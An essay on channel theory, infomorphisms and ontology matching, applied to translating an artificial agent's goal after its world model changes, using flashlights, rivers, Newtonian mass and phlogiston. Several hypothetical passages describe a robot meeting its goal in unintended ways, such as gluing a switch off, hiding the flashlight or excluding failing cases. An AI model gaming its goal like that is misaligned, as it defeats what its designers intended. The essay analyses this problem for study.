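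$$\frac{\Gamma^{-h} \vdash \Delta^{-h} \ \text{ for pairs}}{\Gamma \vdash \Delta \ \text{ for flashlights}}\ (h\text{-Intro}) \qquad \frac{\Gamma^{h} \vdash \Delta^{h} \ \text{ for flashlights}}{\Gamma \vdash \Delta \ \text{ for pairs}}\ (h\text{-Elim})$$

Each rule lets us infer the constraint below the line from the one above it. $\Gamma^{h}$ contains the translations of the types in $\Gamma$, and $\Gamma^{-h}$ contains the types whose translations are in $\Gamma$.

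Suppose that Judith's flashlight is on and lit, that Miranda's is off, and that both are in working order. Their bulbs and switches make four pairs:

| Bulb | Switch | Connected by | LIT ⊢ LIVE | ON ⊢ LIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judith's (lit) | Judith's (on) | Judith's flashlight | Holds | Holds |
| Miranda's (unlit) | Miranda's (off) | Miranda's flashlight | Holds | Holds |
| Judith's (lit) | Miranda's (off) | Nothing | Holds | Holds |
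| Miranda's (unlit) | Judith's (on) | Nothing | Holds | Fails |

$\text{LIT} \vdash \text{LIVE}$ holds for every pair, so by $h$-Intro its translation holds for both flashlights. This rule always preserves validity, because if a flashlight violated the conclusion, its bulb and switch would violate the premise.

$h$-Elim does not preserve validity. The translation of $\text{ON} \vdash \text{LIT}$ holds for both flashlights, but the constraint itself fails when we pair Judith's switch with Miranda's bulb. Any counterexample to a conclusion of $h$-Elim must be an unconnected pair, because a flashlight that connected the pair would violate the premise.

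Barwise and Seligman use a local logic to record where such a constraint is reliable. A local logic consists of a classification, a set of constraints, and a set of normal tokens, which obey all of the constraints. After $h$-Elim, the normal tokens are the pairs that a flashlight connects. The pair of Judith's bulb and Miranda's switch is not a normal token, and it obeys $\text{ON} \vdash \text{LIT}$ only because Miranda's switch happens to be off.

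An engineer in a nuclear reactor's control room uses both rules. She reasons from the gauges to the plant as a whole, and from the plant to the inside of the reactor. Her conclusions hold for a reactor connected to those gauges and may be wrong about any other. The same limit applies to an agent that reasons from its camera image to a diamond.

### A dead battery

Judith's switch may be on while her bulb is unlit because the battery is dead. Barwise and Seligman conclude that the constraint $\text{ON} \vdash \text{LIT}$ belongs to a channel whose core contains only flashlights in working order, so her dead battery does not make it false. A wider channel might have the same types but also include flashlights with dead batteries. They call this channel a refinement. $\text{ON} \vdash \text{LIT}$ is not one of its constraints, and the constraints it does have are more reliable because they hold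 for more flashlights. Similarly, if a bottle of gas cracks during an experiment, the thermometer stops carrying information about the pressure, but nobody counts the leak as a counterexample to Boyle's law.

This treatment also offers an answer to a puzzle about reasoning with exceptions. In classical logic, a valid argument stays valid when premises are added. If "the switch is on" entails "the bulb is lit", then "the switch is on and the battery is dead" should entail it too. AI researchers have devised nonclassical logics partly to block such inferences. Barwise and Seligman think the classical rule is sound within any one channel, but that when somebody mentions a dead battery, people move to the wider channel, where the original constraint does not hold.

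Fields and Glazebrook (2018), in *A mosaic of Chu spaces and Channel Theory*, give an example in which an exception leads to a new logic. Someone who has seen only flying birds has the constraint $\text{BIRD} \vdash \text{FLY}$. A penguin is an abnormal token in that local logic. Once the observer counts penguins as normal, the new logic has more normal tokens and fewer constraints.

The theory permits both responses, so someone can keep a constraint despite any evidence by calling every failure abnormal. Barwise and Seligman accept that a system's regularities are relative to the channel chosen to analyse it. This does little harm when a person is explaining how flashlights work, but it is dangerous in a goal, because an agent could keep a constraint true by excluding the flashlights that violate it.

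### Bringing about a type or keeping a constraint

Using channel theory to define an artificial agent's goal extends Barwise and Seligman's work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) describes how we get from proximal information (there is smoke) to distal information (there is fire) by knowing that the two are correlated. A goal defined over such a regularity could require the agent either to bring about the distal type, which is picked out by its links to proximal types, or to keep the link itself in force.

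Suppose a robot looks after Judith's flashlight. It can detect the position of the switch and the reading, HIGH or LOW, of a photocell aimed at the bulb. The designers want the bulb to be lit, and they try to pick out the type "lit" by its link to the photocell.

The designers might tell the robot to bring about a type that a HIGH reading carries information about. But in a working flashlight, a HIGH reading carries the information that the battery is charged as well as that the bulb is lit, so the robot could charge the battery and leave the flashlight off. The designers might then require that the type also guarantee a HIGH reading. This rules out the charged battery, since a charged flashlight can be off, but still allows the type in which the switch is on, which always goes with a HIGH reading while the flashlight works. If the battery dies, a robot with this goal could turn on the switch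 and stop.

The designers can exclude the switch by adding flashlights with dead batteries to the classification, because in those flashlights the switch can be on while the reading is LOW. But adding more cases can exclude the intended type too. If they add a case in which somebody shines another lamp at the photocell, the reading is HIGH while the bulb is dark, so the bulb's being lit is no longer linked to the reading in both directions. The type that remains linked is "light is falling on the photocell". To get the intended goal, the designers have to require the link to cover the dead battery but let it ignore the other lamp as an abnormal case, a choice that doesn't follow from the definition of a channel.

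Even a robot that has the right type can bring it about in an unwanted way, such as by connecting the bulb directly to a generator. The bulb would stay lit, but the switch would no longer control it, so Judith could not signal SOS.

This suggests that the designers should want the robot to maintain the constraint $\text{ON} \vdash \text{LIT}$. But a token satisfies a constraint whenever it is not of all the types on the left, so the robot could glue the switch in the off position and no flashlight would ever violate the constraint. Adding the reverse constraint, $\text{LIT} \vdash \text{ON}$, would stop the robot from using the generator while the switch is off, but a flashlight that is always off and always dark satisfies both constraints.

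Judith needs the bulb to respond when she presses the switch. Barwise and Seligman express this kind of requirement in their example of a staircase light with two switches and a slider. They classify acts, each of which has a state of the circuit before it and another after it. One of their constraints is that if the bulb is off and somebody flips a switch, the bulb will be on afterwards. A similar constraint for Judith's flashlight would rule out a switch that moves without lighting the bulb. But the constraint holds trivially if nobody ever presses the switch, so the robot could satisfy it by hiding the flashlight.

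The designers would therefore have to include acts that could happen but don't. Barwise and Seligman let the theorist decide whether to include idealized tokens for unrealized possibilities. For a goal, someone has to decide this in advance, and the agent may later change its mind about what is possible.

### An exact translation

A goal to bring about a type can survive a change of world model if and only if there is an infomorphism from the old classification to the new one. For example, Barwise and Seligman define a classification for each time zone, with times as tokens and clock readings as types. The infomorphism from Eastern to Pacific time keeps every token the same and subtracts three hours from every reading. If a machine's goal is to unlock a door at 12:05 a.m. Eastern time, its translated goal is to unlock it at 9:05 p.m. Pacific time. If the machine switched to Pacific time but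 kept the reading 12:05 a.m., it would unlock the door three hours late.

The general argument takes only a few steps. Let $A$ be the old classification, $B$ the new one and $f$ an infomorphism from $A$ to $B$. The type map translates old types into new ones, and the token map takes each new token to an old one. Suppose the goal is a type $\gamma$ of $A$, so that the old utility $U(a)$ is 1 if $a$ is of type $\gamma$ and 0 otherwise. Let the new utility $U'(b)$ be 1 if $b$ is of the translated type $f^{\wedge}(\gamma)$ and 0 otherwise. Then

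$$U'(b)=1 \;\Leftrightarrow\; b \vDash_B f^{\wedge}(\gamma) \;\Leftrightarrow\; f^{\vee}(b) \vDash_A \gamma \;\Leftrightarrow\; U(f^{\vee}(b))=1$$

The middle step is the biconditional that defines an infomorphism. So the translated utility is the old utility composed with the token map, $U' = U \circ f^{\vee}$. The same holds for a utility with more than two values. If every old token is of exactly one of the types $\gamma_1, \dots, \gamma_n$, and tokens of type $\gamma_i$ have utility $u_i$, we can translate each type separately and keep its utility $u_i$.

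World models usually have states, and Barwise and Seligman prove a result that covers them. Suppose that $p$ maps each new state to an old state, and that whenever a new token is in state $s'$, the token map sends it to an old token in state $p(s')$. Then $p$ and the token map give an infomorphism that translates each set of old states into the set of new states that $p$ sends into it. The utility of a new state $s'$ is $U(p(s'))$. The map $p$ is the deterministic form of de Blanc's $\phi$, in which $\phi(s \mid s')$ is 1 when $s = p(s')$ and 0 otherwise.

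Infomorphisms also compose. If another infomorphism $k$ runs from $B$ to a newer classification, the goal becomes $U \circ f^{\vee} \circ k^{\vee}$. The agent gets the same goal whether it translates in two stages or in one step with the composite map. De Blanc's approximate maps do not guarantee this.

Allwein, Yang and Harrison, whose work Fields and Glazebrook describe, already have something close to a goal. They treat a decision as an infomorphism. When somebody decides to walk home or catch the bus, the token map sends the state in which they decide to the outcome of that decision. The type map sends a proposition about outcomes, such as "keeping fit", to the set of states from which the decision leads to such an outcome. Translating a goal uses the same mathematics, but the map then connects an old ontology with a new one instead of connecting choices with results.

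### From switch and bulb to circuit

Suppose the robot starts with a model that contains only bulbs and switches. The model's tokens are all pairs of a bulb and a switch, and its local logic has the constraint $\text{ON} \vdash \text{LIT}$, which holds for normal pairs. The robot's goal is that the bulb be lit. The robot then learns about circuits and adopts a model with one variable for whether the switch contacts are open or closed and another for whether the battery is charged or dead. For simplicity, assume that every flashlight has a good bulb, so current flows exactly when the contacts are closed and the battery is charged.

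The token map takes each flashlight to its bulb and switch. ON translates into "the contacts are closed" and LIT into "the contacts are closed and the battery is charged". The four new states then have these old counterparts:

| Contacts | Battery | Old state | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Charged | On, lit | 1 |
| Closed | Dead | On, unlit | 0 |
| Open | Charged | Off, unlit | 0 |
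| Open | Dead | Off, unlit | 0 |

With the old states in the order (on, lit), (on, unlit), (off, lit), (off, unlit) and the new states in the order of the table, we can write the same translation in de Blanc's notation:

$$U\phi = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0 & 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Each column of $\phi$ has a single 1. The third row has no 1s because no new state corresponds to a lit bulb with its switch off. If the battery is dead, the robot now has a reason to replace it, although its old model did not include batteries.

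The translation also preserves mistakes in the goal. If the designers had made ON the goal, because a switch was easier to describe than light, the translated utility would be $(1,1,0,0)$, and a closed switch with a dead battery would have utility 1. An infomorphism cannot show that the designers wanted something other than the goal they specified.

The translated utility also doesn't depend on differences that the old model lacked. The last two rows of the table have the same old state, so the robot has no preference between a charged battery and a dead one while the flashlight is off. Judith would prefer a charged one, because she may need the flashlight tonight. Colthurst raised the same objection to translated utilities that rise in steps, and it still applies when the translation is exact.

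A vague goal raises another difficulty. In the model of the staircase light, the brightness of the bulb is

$$r_1 = |r_2 - r_3|\,\frac{3r_4 + 1}{4}$$

where $r_2$ and $r_3$ are 0 or 1 for the positions of the two switches and $r_4$ runs from 0 to 1 for the height of the slider. Barwise and Seligman want to translate "dim", "medium" and "bright" into ranges of $r_1$, and they allow different viewers to use different ranges. A slider nine-tenths of the way up gives a brightness of 0.925. The constraint that a lit bulb with its slider up is bright therefore holds only for a viewer who counts everything above 0.925 as bright. Each viewer's goal of a bright bulb has an exact translation, but the new model supplies only the number and not the threshold.

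### When no exact translation exists

The circuit example works because the old classification contained pairs that were abnormal under its own logic. If it had contained only working flashlights, no infomorphism could have translated both ON and LIT as intended. The token map would have had to take a flashlight with a dead battery to a flashlight in the old classification that was on but unlit, and there would have been none.

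This limit is general, because the rule $h$-Intro carries constraints in the same direction as the type map. Every constraint that holds for all tokens in the old classification must also hold, after translation, in the new one. An agent that discovers an exception to a law it thought was universal therefore cannot exactly translate all the types in that law. Barwise and Seligman's refinement does not help, because its infomorphism runs from the wider classification to the narrower one. It shows that each working flashlight is also a flashlight in the wider sense, but a flashlight with a dead battery still has no old counterpart whose utility the agent could assign to it.

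One remedy is to classify the parts separately, so that combinations the agent thinks are impossible still count as tokens. The other is to translate only the types that the goal mentions. Barwise and Seligman extend the staircase model with a variable for whether the house has power. During a power cut, the bulb can be dark while the two switches are in opposite positions, which the old model excludes. A goal about the bulb can still be translated exactly if the old classification contains only bulbs and their brightness.

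This creates a tension in the proposal to define goals by connections. The links between a bulb, its switch and a photocell help to pick out the right type. But if the designers build those links into the old classification as universal constraints, discovering any exception can prevent an exact translation. A goal about bulbs alone is less exposed to such exceptions, but it has fewer links to identify it. Local logics reduce this tension by letting a constraint have abnormal tokens, though someone must then say which tokens are abnormal.

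An exact translation can also fail because the new model is too coarse. A token map belongs to an infomorphism if and only if, for each old type, some new type picks out exactly the new tokens whose counterparts have the old type. Barwise and Seligman set finding this condition as an exercise. Suppose that bulbs can burn out and the circuit model still describes only the contacts and the battery. Two flashlights could then have closed contacts and charged batteries while only one was lit. No type in the new model would separate them, so LIT would have no exact translation. The function $U \circ f^{\vee}$ would still assign the right utility to each flashlight, but the agent could not work out that utility from its description of the flashlight.

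### Where the maps come from

Many pairs of maps can satisfy the biconditional. Suppose the old classification sorts bulbs into LIT and UNLIT and the new one sorts them into GLOWING and DARK. We can translate LIT as DARK and UNLIT as GLOWING, provided that the token map takes each dark bulb to a lit one and each glowing bulb to an unlit one. This pair satisfies the biconditional but reverses the goal. Requiring the token map to take each bulb to itself rules the pair out, but that requirement comes from outside the mathematics.

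Barwise and Seligman expect a theorist to choose a system's parts, types and tokens, but they give no procedure for an agent to learn an infomorphism from experience. Fields and Glazebrook describe how Kikuchi and colleagues connected channel theory with learning by representing a three-layer neural network as a channel. Each token of the core is a complete setting of the network's weights, and the token maps pick out the weights that lead into and out of the middle layer. An algorithm for changing the weights then corresponds to a local logic on the core. This describes learning within one network, so a designer who wants to carry a goal from one network to another would still need the maps between them.

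One missing piece is a way to recognize an object as the same one seen before. Fields and Glazebrook apply channel theory to this problem in human perception. They start with object files, the mind's first representations of objects before it has categorized them, and then cover how people identify individual objects and track them over time. Their "cone-cocone diagrams" combine maps into a shared classification, as in a channel, with maps out of one. The diagrams represent the inferences that link separate object tokens into the history of one lasting object. Fields and Glazebrook complain that re-identification has largely been neglected in AI systems, where the identity and persistence of objects are taken for granted. The exact translation of a goal depends on the same assumption, since its token map already matches each new flashlight with the right old bulb and switch. Fields and Glazebrook's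 account describes how a perceiver might make such matches, but it does not guarantee that the matches are correct.

If an agent has several models at once, channel theory can at least expose some conflicts among the maps between them. Barwise and Seligman prove that any collection of classifications and infomorphisms has a "minimal cover", a channel that joins all of them and is unique apart from relabelling. Each of its connections is a family of tokens, one from each classification, on which all the maps agree. If one infomorphism matched every bulb with itself and another matched lit bulbs with unlit ones, the two would never agree and the cover would have no connections. Barwise and Seligman call such a system completely incoherent. An agent could treat the lack of connections as a warning, though it would not show which map was wrong.

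The theory also has no degrees of reliability. Barwise and Seligman recognize that some processes are more reliable than others, but a constraint must hold for every normal token. If a flashlight fails once in a thousand presses, the theorist must either call the failure abnormal or give up $\text{ON} \vdash \text{LIT}$. An agent choosing between two flashlights needs to know how often each fails. De Blanc's stochastic map can represent uncertainty about a translation, but exact infomorphisms cannot. Fields and Glazebrook mention a more general kind of classification in which the relation between a token and a type can take values other than yes and no. Those values could include probabilities, but someone would still have to decide how closely two classifications must agree for a goal to carry over.

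*Towards an Inferentialist Account of Information Through Proof-Theoretic Semantics* (Collinson, Eckhardt and Pym, 2026) reworks the theory. It starts from Dretske's view that information must be about something, true and capable of transmission, but replaces truth with inferability. A statement counts as information if someone can derive it from a "base", a set of rules that lead from some simple statements to others. The paper's unit of information, the inferon, gets its meaning from a shared base that describes its context and a smaller base of its own. A message succeeds if the receiver can derive what it is about by combining the rules in the message with those the receiver already has.

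On this account, an ontology shift might appear as a change of base. A designer could check whether "the bulb is lit" was still derivable from what the agent detects. This would test whether the agent could still use the concept, which an infomorphism alone does not do. Collinson and colleagues require the inferences to be valid, and conjecture that this preserves a version of Dretske's demand for truth. But validity depends on the rules in the base. Barwise and Seligman had already considered defining information by what a person can legitimately infer. They pointed out that if Miranda had inferred from the flashes that giant fireflies were on the mountain, the flashes would have misinformed her. An agent with a bad enough rule could likewise derive that the bulb was lit when it was not.

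## Rivers, fleuves and mass: when new concepts cut across old ones

English speakers sort watercourses by size, calling a large one a river and a small one a stream. French speakers sort them by where they end, calling one that runs into the sea a *fleuve* and one that runs into another river a *rivière*. Kalfoglou and Schorlemmer's *IF-Map* uses this example, taken from the computer scientist John Sowa, to show how channel theory can relate two vocabularies when neither is just a more detailed version of the other. An agent that replaced the English concepts with the French ones would start distinguishing watercourses by where they end and would no longer distinguish them by size.

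They link three American watercourses with three French ones of the same kind. The Mississippi and the Rhône are large and reach the sea. The Ohio and the Saône are also large but flow into other rivers, and the Captina and the Roubion are small and flow into other rivers. Each pair is a connection, a token in the core of a channel, and has types from both languages:

| Connection | River | Stream | Fleuve | Rivière |
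|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi and Rhône | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ohio and Saône | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Captina and Roubion | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The only fleuve in the table is also a river, so every fleuve is a river. The only stream is also a rivière, so every stream is a rivière. Neither constraint holds in reverse, because the Ohio and the Saône are each a river and a rivière.

Suppose an agent's goal assigns utility 1 to protecting a river and 0 to protecting a stream. The agent then replaces its English concepts with the French ones. Protecting a fleuve still has utility 1. But protecting a rivière should have utility 1 if it is like the Ohio and 0 if it is like the Captina. The agent no longer has a concept that separates the two, so its goal is undefined on rivières.

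The agent could protect every rivière, which would waste effort on creeks, or protect none, which would abandon the Ohio. De Blanc's method averages the two cases, so protecting any rivière would have a utility of one half, and the agent would care as much about the Captina as about the Ohio.

### A test for carrying a goal over

The same problem can arise between any two classifications. A type in the old classification carries over to the new one if some combination of new types, built with "and", "or" and "not", picks out exactly the connections that have the old type. Such a combination exists exactly when no two connections agree on all the new types but differ on the old type.

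To see why, suppose that two connections agree on all the new types but only one of them is a river. Any rule in the new terms treats them alike, so it is wrong about one of them. Now suppose that there is no such pair, and group the connections by their new types. Each group contains either only rivers or no rivers, so the rule "belongs to one of the river groups" picks out exactly the rivers. For a goal with more than two levels of utility, the test is that connections that agree on all the new types have the same utility.

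An infomorphism needs only one new type for each old one, so this test is more lenient than the exact translation of the flashlight's goal. The French and English river concepts still fail it in both directions. A French agent that protected only fleuves could not translate its goal into English concepts, because the Mississippi and the Ohio are both rivers but only the Mississippi is a fleuve. If the new concepts had merely subdivided the old ones, no goal could have failed, since any two things in the same subdivision would also be in the same old category.

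An agent that added the French concepts to its English ones would also pass. When Kalfoglou and Schorlemmer merge the two vocabularies, the new hierarchy includes "river and rivière", a concept from neither vocabulary that covers the Ohio and the Saône. So an agent can handle cross-cutting concepts by keeping the old concepts used in its goal. It must then still measure the size of rivers, even if size no longer helps it predict anything.

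Suppose somebody adds a fourth connection between two brooks, one American and one French, that run across a beach into the sea. This pair is both a stream and a fleuve, so it breaks the constraints that every fleuve is a river and that every stream is a rivière. It also breaks two more that Schorlemmer and Kalfoglou derive from the same example in *A Channel-Theoretic Foundation for Ontology Coordination*: everything is a river or a rivière, and nothing is both a fleuve and a stream. All four fail because each excludes small streams that reach the sea. The brooks also make the goal undefined on fleuves, which now include both the Mississippi and a brook.

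Kalfoglou and Schorlemmer remark that the absence of such streams was crucial to their hierarchy of concepts. The carry-over test depends on the choice of examples in the same way. If the table had contained only the first and last pairs, "river" would have carried over perfectly as "fleuve", and the agent would have had no warning before it came to the Ohio. Adding connections can turn a pass into a failure but never the reverse, so a pass means little unless the connections are varied.

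The connections also have to be correct. Suppose somebody had paired the Mississippi with the Saône, the Ohio with the Roubion and the Captina with the Rhône. The two rivers, the Mississippi and the Ohio, would then be paired with rivières and the stream with a fleuve, so the goal would pass the test and become "protect rivières". In France, the agent would protect the Roubion and neglect the Rhône. Schorlemmer and Kalfoglou admit that it is unclear where two agents would get the understanding needed to pair the watercourses correctly.

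They propose that the agents exchange examples instead. One agent reports that the Ohio is a river, and the other classifies the Ohio and replies that it is a rivière. Each token is now one watercourse with two classifications, so nobody has to decide which American river resembles which French one. If the agents have discussed only the Ohio and the Roubion, their shared theory wrongly includes the constraint that everything is a rivière until one of them mentions a river that reaches the sea. The method also assumes that each agent can recognize the other's examples as flowing water.

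An agent that changes its own world model could do something similar by running its old and new classifiers side by side on the same rivers. It would have the advantage of observing one world with one set of sensors. But it must do this before it discards the old model, and the old classifier must still work on whatever the agent now perceives.

### Matching ontologies by program

In knowledge engineering, an ontology is an explicit list of concepts and relations that programmers write so that different databases can share data. IF-Map is a program that searches for infomorphisms between a reference ontology and a local ontology. The parties sharing data have agreed on the reference ontology, which contains no instances. One of them has filled the local ontology with its own instances.

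In Kalfoglou and Schorlemmer's worked example, the reference ontology has the concepts "building", "vehicle" and "car", and a relation "has parking space for" that runs from buildings to vehicles. Everything is either a building or a vehicle, nothing is both, and every car is a vehicle. The local ontology has the concepts "house", "cottage" and "automobile". It contains three houses, two of which are cottages, and three automobiles. It also has two relations, "has garage for" and "has shelter for". After translating both ontologies into the programming language Prolog, the program works as follows:

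1. It invents instances for the reference ontology, one for each combination of concepts that the constraints allow. Of the eight combinations, they allow three: a building, a vehicle that is a car, and a vehicle that is not a car.
2. It picks a local relation to match "has parking space for", such as "has shelter for".
3. Because the reference relation runs from buildings to vehicles, it classifies the three houses as buildings and the three automobiles as vehicles.
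4. It looks for local concepts with exactly those instances. "Building" becomes "house" and "vehicle" becomes "automobile".
5. It fills in the remaining concept so that every local instance matches one of the invented ones. "Car" has to become "automobile", because any other choice would make some building a car.

"Vehicle" and "car" have become the same concept, so a goal about vehicles that are not cars would apply to nothing in the local ontology.

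Kalfoglou and Schorlemmer found that the program could make wrong matches if it used structure alone. Suppose the reference ontology has a relation "has job title" from employees to strings of text, and the local ontology has a relation "authored by" from strings to employees. The program would match the two relations, turning employees into strings and strings into employees. This resembles the reversed corridor, which scored as well as the original. To prevent it, the program first looks for relations with the same name in both ontologies, such as "published by", and checks whether the concepts they relate also have the same names. If they don't, it searches up and down the hierarchy for concepts that do. It then keeps these matches fixed while searching for the rest. If this fails, an engineer has to classify some instances by hand. De Blanc required a translation to ignore labels, but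 in practice IF-Map relies on them.

Kalfoglou and Schorlemmer tried the program on the ontologies of computer science departments in the UK. People from the five participating universities had jointly built a reference ontology with about 65 concepts and 45 relations. In one case study, the program mapped it to the ontologies of Southampton and Edinburgh, which had a few hundred concepts and between 5,000 and 18,000 instances. The program matched "document" with Southampton's "publication" and "has appellation" with its "title". The second match was right only because "title" there applied to people, and it would have been wrong in an ontology where "title" meant the title of a paper.

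Kalfoglou and Schorlemmer call this a success, by which they mean that the program generated mappings. They did not count how many were correct, and their experiments were still unfinished. The program's running time also grew exponentially with the number of concepts, so they had to map small fragments first and build outwards.

The need for an agreed reference ontology is a more serious limit for a goal. Designers could use the ontology in which they wrote the goal as the reference and treat the agent's new model as the local one. The departments had helped write the reference that their ontologies were supposed to fit, but a model that an agent learns for itself may not fit the designers' ontology. If the model contains an exception to one of the designers' constraints, there may be no correct map for the program to find.

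Schorlemmer and Kalfoglou (2003), in *Using Information-Flow Theory to Enable Semantic Interoperability*, applied the theory to government ministries, treating responsibilities as the things to be matched. In Britain, the Home Office handled passports and immigration, and the Foreign Office promoted productive relations with other countries. In the United States, the State Department handled passports and productive relations, and the Justice Department handled immigration. The Home Office and the State Department overlapped only in part, as "river" and "rivière" do. An agent told to audit the Home Office would not know whether to audit the State Department. Schorlemmer and Kalfoglou assumed the matches for these three responsibilities, out of five on each side, and left finding them to other methods.

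Kalfoglou and Schorlemmer later concluded, in *The Information Flow Approach to Ontology-Based Semantic Alignment*, that every match between ontologies is relative to some reference theory, even if nobody has written it down. A person who matches concepts by hand relies on background knowledge, and an automatic matcher has to get that knowledge from somewhere else. One method they describe, by Giunchiglia and Shvaiko, takes word senses from the lexical database WordNet, turns concepts into logical formulas and uses a solver to check how the formulas are related.

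Other methods they describe rely on examples. In a protocol by van Diggelen and colleagues, one agent sends another some positive and negative examples of a concept, and the receiver classifies them with its own concepts. The negative examples would help with the rivers. If a French agent learned that the Ohio was an example of a river and the Captina was not, it would classify both as rivières, and could then tell that it had no concept equivalent to "river".

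### Mass, genes and phlogiston

"River" has no exact translation into French. Newton's concept of mass has the opposite problem, because relativity offers two translations. A body's rest mass $m_0$ doesn't depend on its speed, but its relativistic mass $m$ grows with its speed $v$:

$$m = \frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. At $v = 0.6c$, the square root is $\sqrt{1 - 0.36} = 0.8$, so the relativistic mass is $1/0.8 = 1.25$ times the rest mass. At the speed of an airliner, the difference is less than one part in a trillion.

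The philosopher Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that there is no fact about which of the two quantities Newtonians meant by "mass". As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes his view, the word partially referred to both.

A goal about Newtonian mass passes the carry-over test, because no two of the slow bodies that Newtonians weighed had the same rest mass and relativistic mass but clearly different Newtonian masses. But rest mass and relativistic mass can both translate Newtonian mass for all of those bodies. The connections determine a goal only for combinations of new types that occur among them, and no Newtonian had weighed a body moving at 0.6 times the speed of light, where the two masses differ. So a concept can fail to carry over because no translation fits the connections, or because several fit and differ on new cases.

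Such a disagreement can matter a great deal to an agent whose goal is, say, to gather as much mass as possible. If mass means rest mass, the agent has to find more matter, but if it means relativistic mass, the agent can get 25% more by accelerating its existing matter to 0.6 times the speed of light.

Field returned to the subject in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, with an older example. Before Newton, people did not distinguish mass from weight, and "heavier than" could have meant either "more massive than" or "weighing more than". They used the phrase almost entirely for things on the earth's surface, where more massive things also weigh more. A 10-kilogram rock on the moon has twice the mass of a 5-kilogram rock on the earth but only about a third of its weight. Field holds that it is indeterminate which rock is heavier in the old sense. But a rock with both more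 mass and more weight than another is determinately heavier.

That suggests a cautious policy of counting one outcome as better than another only if it is better on every candidate translation. Gathering more matter would then count as an improvement, but accelerating the same matter would not, because its rest mass would stay the same. The policy gives no guidance when the translations conflict, so an agent choosing between more matter at rest and less matter at high speed might have no reason to choose either.

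A concept can also split into more than two new ones. In *Genes*, Kitcher (1982) describes a standard account in which classical geneticists thought of the gene as the unit of function, recombination (the exchange of material between chromosomes) and mutation. Seymour Benzer's experiments showed that the units of function are typically far larger than the other two. An agent whose goal was to store every gene separately would therefore cut up a chromosome in different places depending on which unit it counted as a gene.

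Kitcher thinks this account is too simple, partly because most classical geneticists never believed that a mutation changed a whole gene. He argues that geneticists had always been talking about segments of chromosomes, though different uses of "gene" referred to different sets of segments. For example, if a gene were whatever produces a trait, fruit flies would have a single gene for eye colour, scattered over several chromosomes. Thomas Hunt Morgan and his successors instead counted many genes that affect eye colour.

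Eighteenth-century chemists believed that combustible substances contained phlogiston and released it when they burned. Modern chemists believe that burning combines a substance with oxygen and that phlogiston doesn't exist. If the tokens of the old classification are portions of phlogiston, a goal about them has lost its object. But if the tokens are samples of charcoal and metal, "rich in phlogiston" roughly corresponds to "combines readily with oxygen", and an agent told to remove the phlogiston from a sample could burn it. In *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, Schurz and Votsis reconstruct the two theories as systems of classification and find that much of the structure survives.

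Quantities don't survive as well. When about 201 grams of mercury turn into red calx, the metal takes up 16 grams of oxygen, so the calx weighs 217 grams. If mercury became calx by losing phlogiston, we might expect it to get lighter, and an agent that measured the phlogiston removed by the weight lost would get a negative number. *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* reports that Kitcher sees no clear difference at first in how well the two theories fitted the evidence, and bases his case against phlogiston on weights like these, which chemists measured in the 1780s.

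Kitcher also argues that the phlogiston theorists sometimes referred to oxygen. His example is Joseph Priestley, who heated the red calx of mercury, collected the gas that came off and called it "dephlogisticated air". When Priestley described breathing this gas, he was referring to what he had collected, which was oxygen. But he referred to nothing when he used the term to mean whatever remains after phlogiston has left the air. The term therefore had no single referent, so Kitcher asks what each token, or particular use, of it referred to.

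On this view, an agent could still carry out some of Priestley's instructions under the new chemistry, such as an order to fill a flask with the gas from the heated calx. But a single use of the term might have depended both on the gas in front of Priestley and on his belief that it was air without phlogiston. Kitcher's rule is to choose the referent that best explains why the speaker said what he did, but two referents might explain a remark equally well.

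### Whether information can settle the choice

Some philosophers think the facts usually determine what a term referred to, even after its theory has changed. In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) accepts that theories define their terms imprecisely, because nothing seems to decide which of a theory's assumptions belong to the definition. But he argues that this doesn't normally make reference indeterminate. For example, it may be unclear whether the definition of "carbon" includes its place in the periodic table or its ability to form diamond, but if the same element satisfies both descriptions, "carbon" refers to that element either way.

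Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, proposes a way to judge whether a term in physics refers without waiting for its theory to be replaced. The test is whether we can specify the referent within the range where the theory is accurate. A designer could use a similar restriction as a safeguard, by letting the agent pursue a goal about mass only at speeds where Newtonian physics is accurate. Within that range, the choice between rest mass and relativistic mass hardly matters. But the restriction only postpones the choice, and an agent that expects to work with fast particles needs an answer.

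Field rejects the idea that there must be an undiscoverable fact about what people before Newton meant by "heavier". He finds it "beyond belief" that this could be like an unanswerable question about the inside of a black hole. Suppose, for example, that an isolated community develops complex numbers and writes the two square roots of −1 as / and \\. We call them $i$ and $-i$. Swapping $i$ and $-i$ throughout a mathematical sentence never changes whether it is true, so nothing in the community's mathematics could show which of its symbols means $i$. The two symbols are tied, like the ends of the unmarked corridor.

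Even Kitcher's account, which makes good use of historical evidence, leaves something for the speaker to decide. He thinks scientists try to follow three maxims: to refer to what others refer to, to refer to natural kinds, and to refer to what they can specify. These can conflict, and he thinks speakers resolve the conflict differently, often without noticing. He imagines one scientist who would abandon a description if it turned out not to pick out a natural kind, and another who would keep it. A historian may be able to find out which policy a past scientist followed, but the designer of an agent has to choose one.

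Knowing the designers' purpose can often help. If they wanted to protect rivers so that barges could use them, the Ohio matters because of its size, and a French agent needs to relearn the distinction between large and small. If they cared about fish that migrate from the sea, the destination of the water matters, and "river" was a poor description of what they wanted. The agent could not learn which purpose the designers had from a more detailed survey of the rivers. It would have to ask the designers or look for other evidence.

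Information about the designers' purposes can settle the choice when they already have a relevant preference. An agent told to gather mass for a building site, for example, could reasonably infer that accelerating bricks wouldn't help. But designers who had never imagined a difference between rest mass and relativistic mass may have had no preference between them, in which case the agent couldn't find one in its records. If the agent asks, they have to form a preference by making a value judgement. A purpose also has to be described in some ontology, so a later discovery may split the concept of "barge" or "fish", just as an earlier one split "mass".

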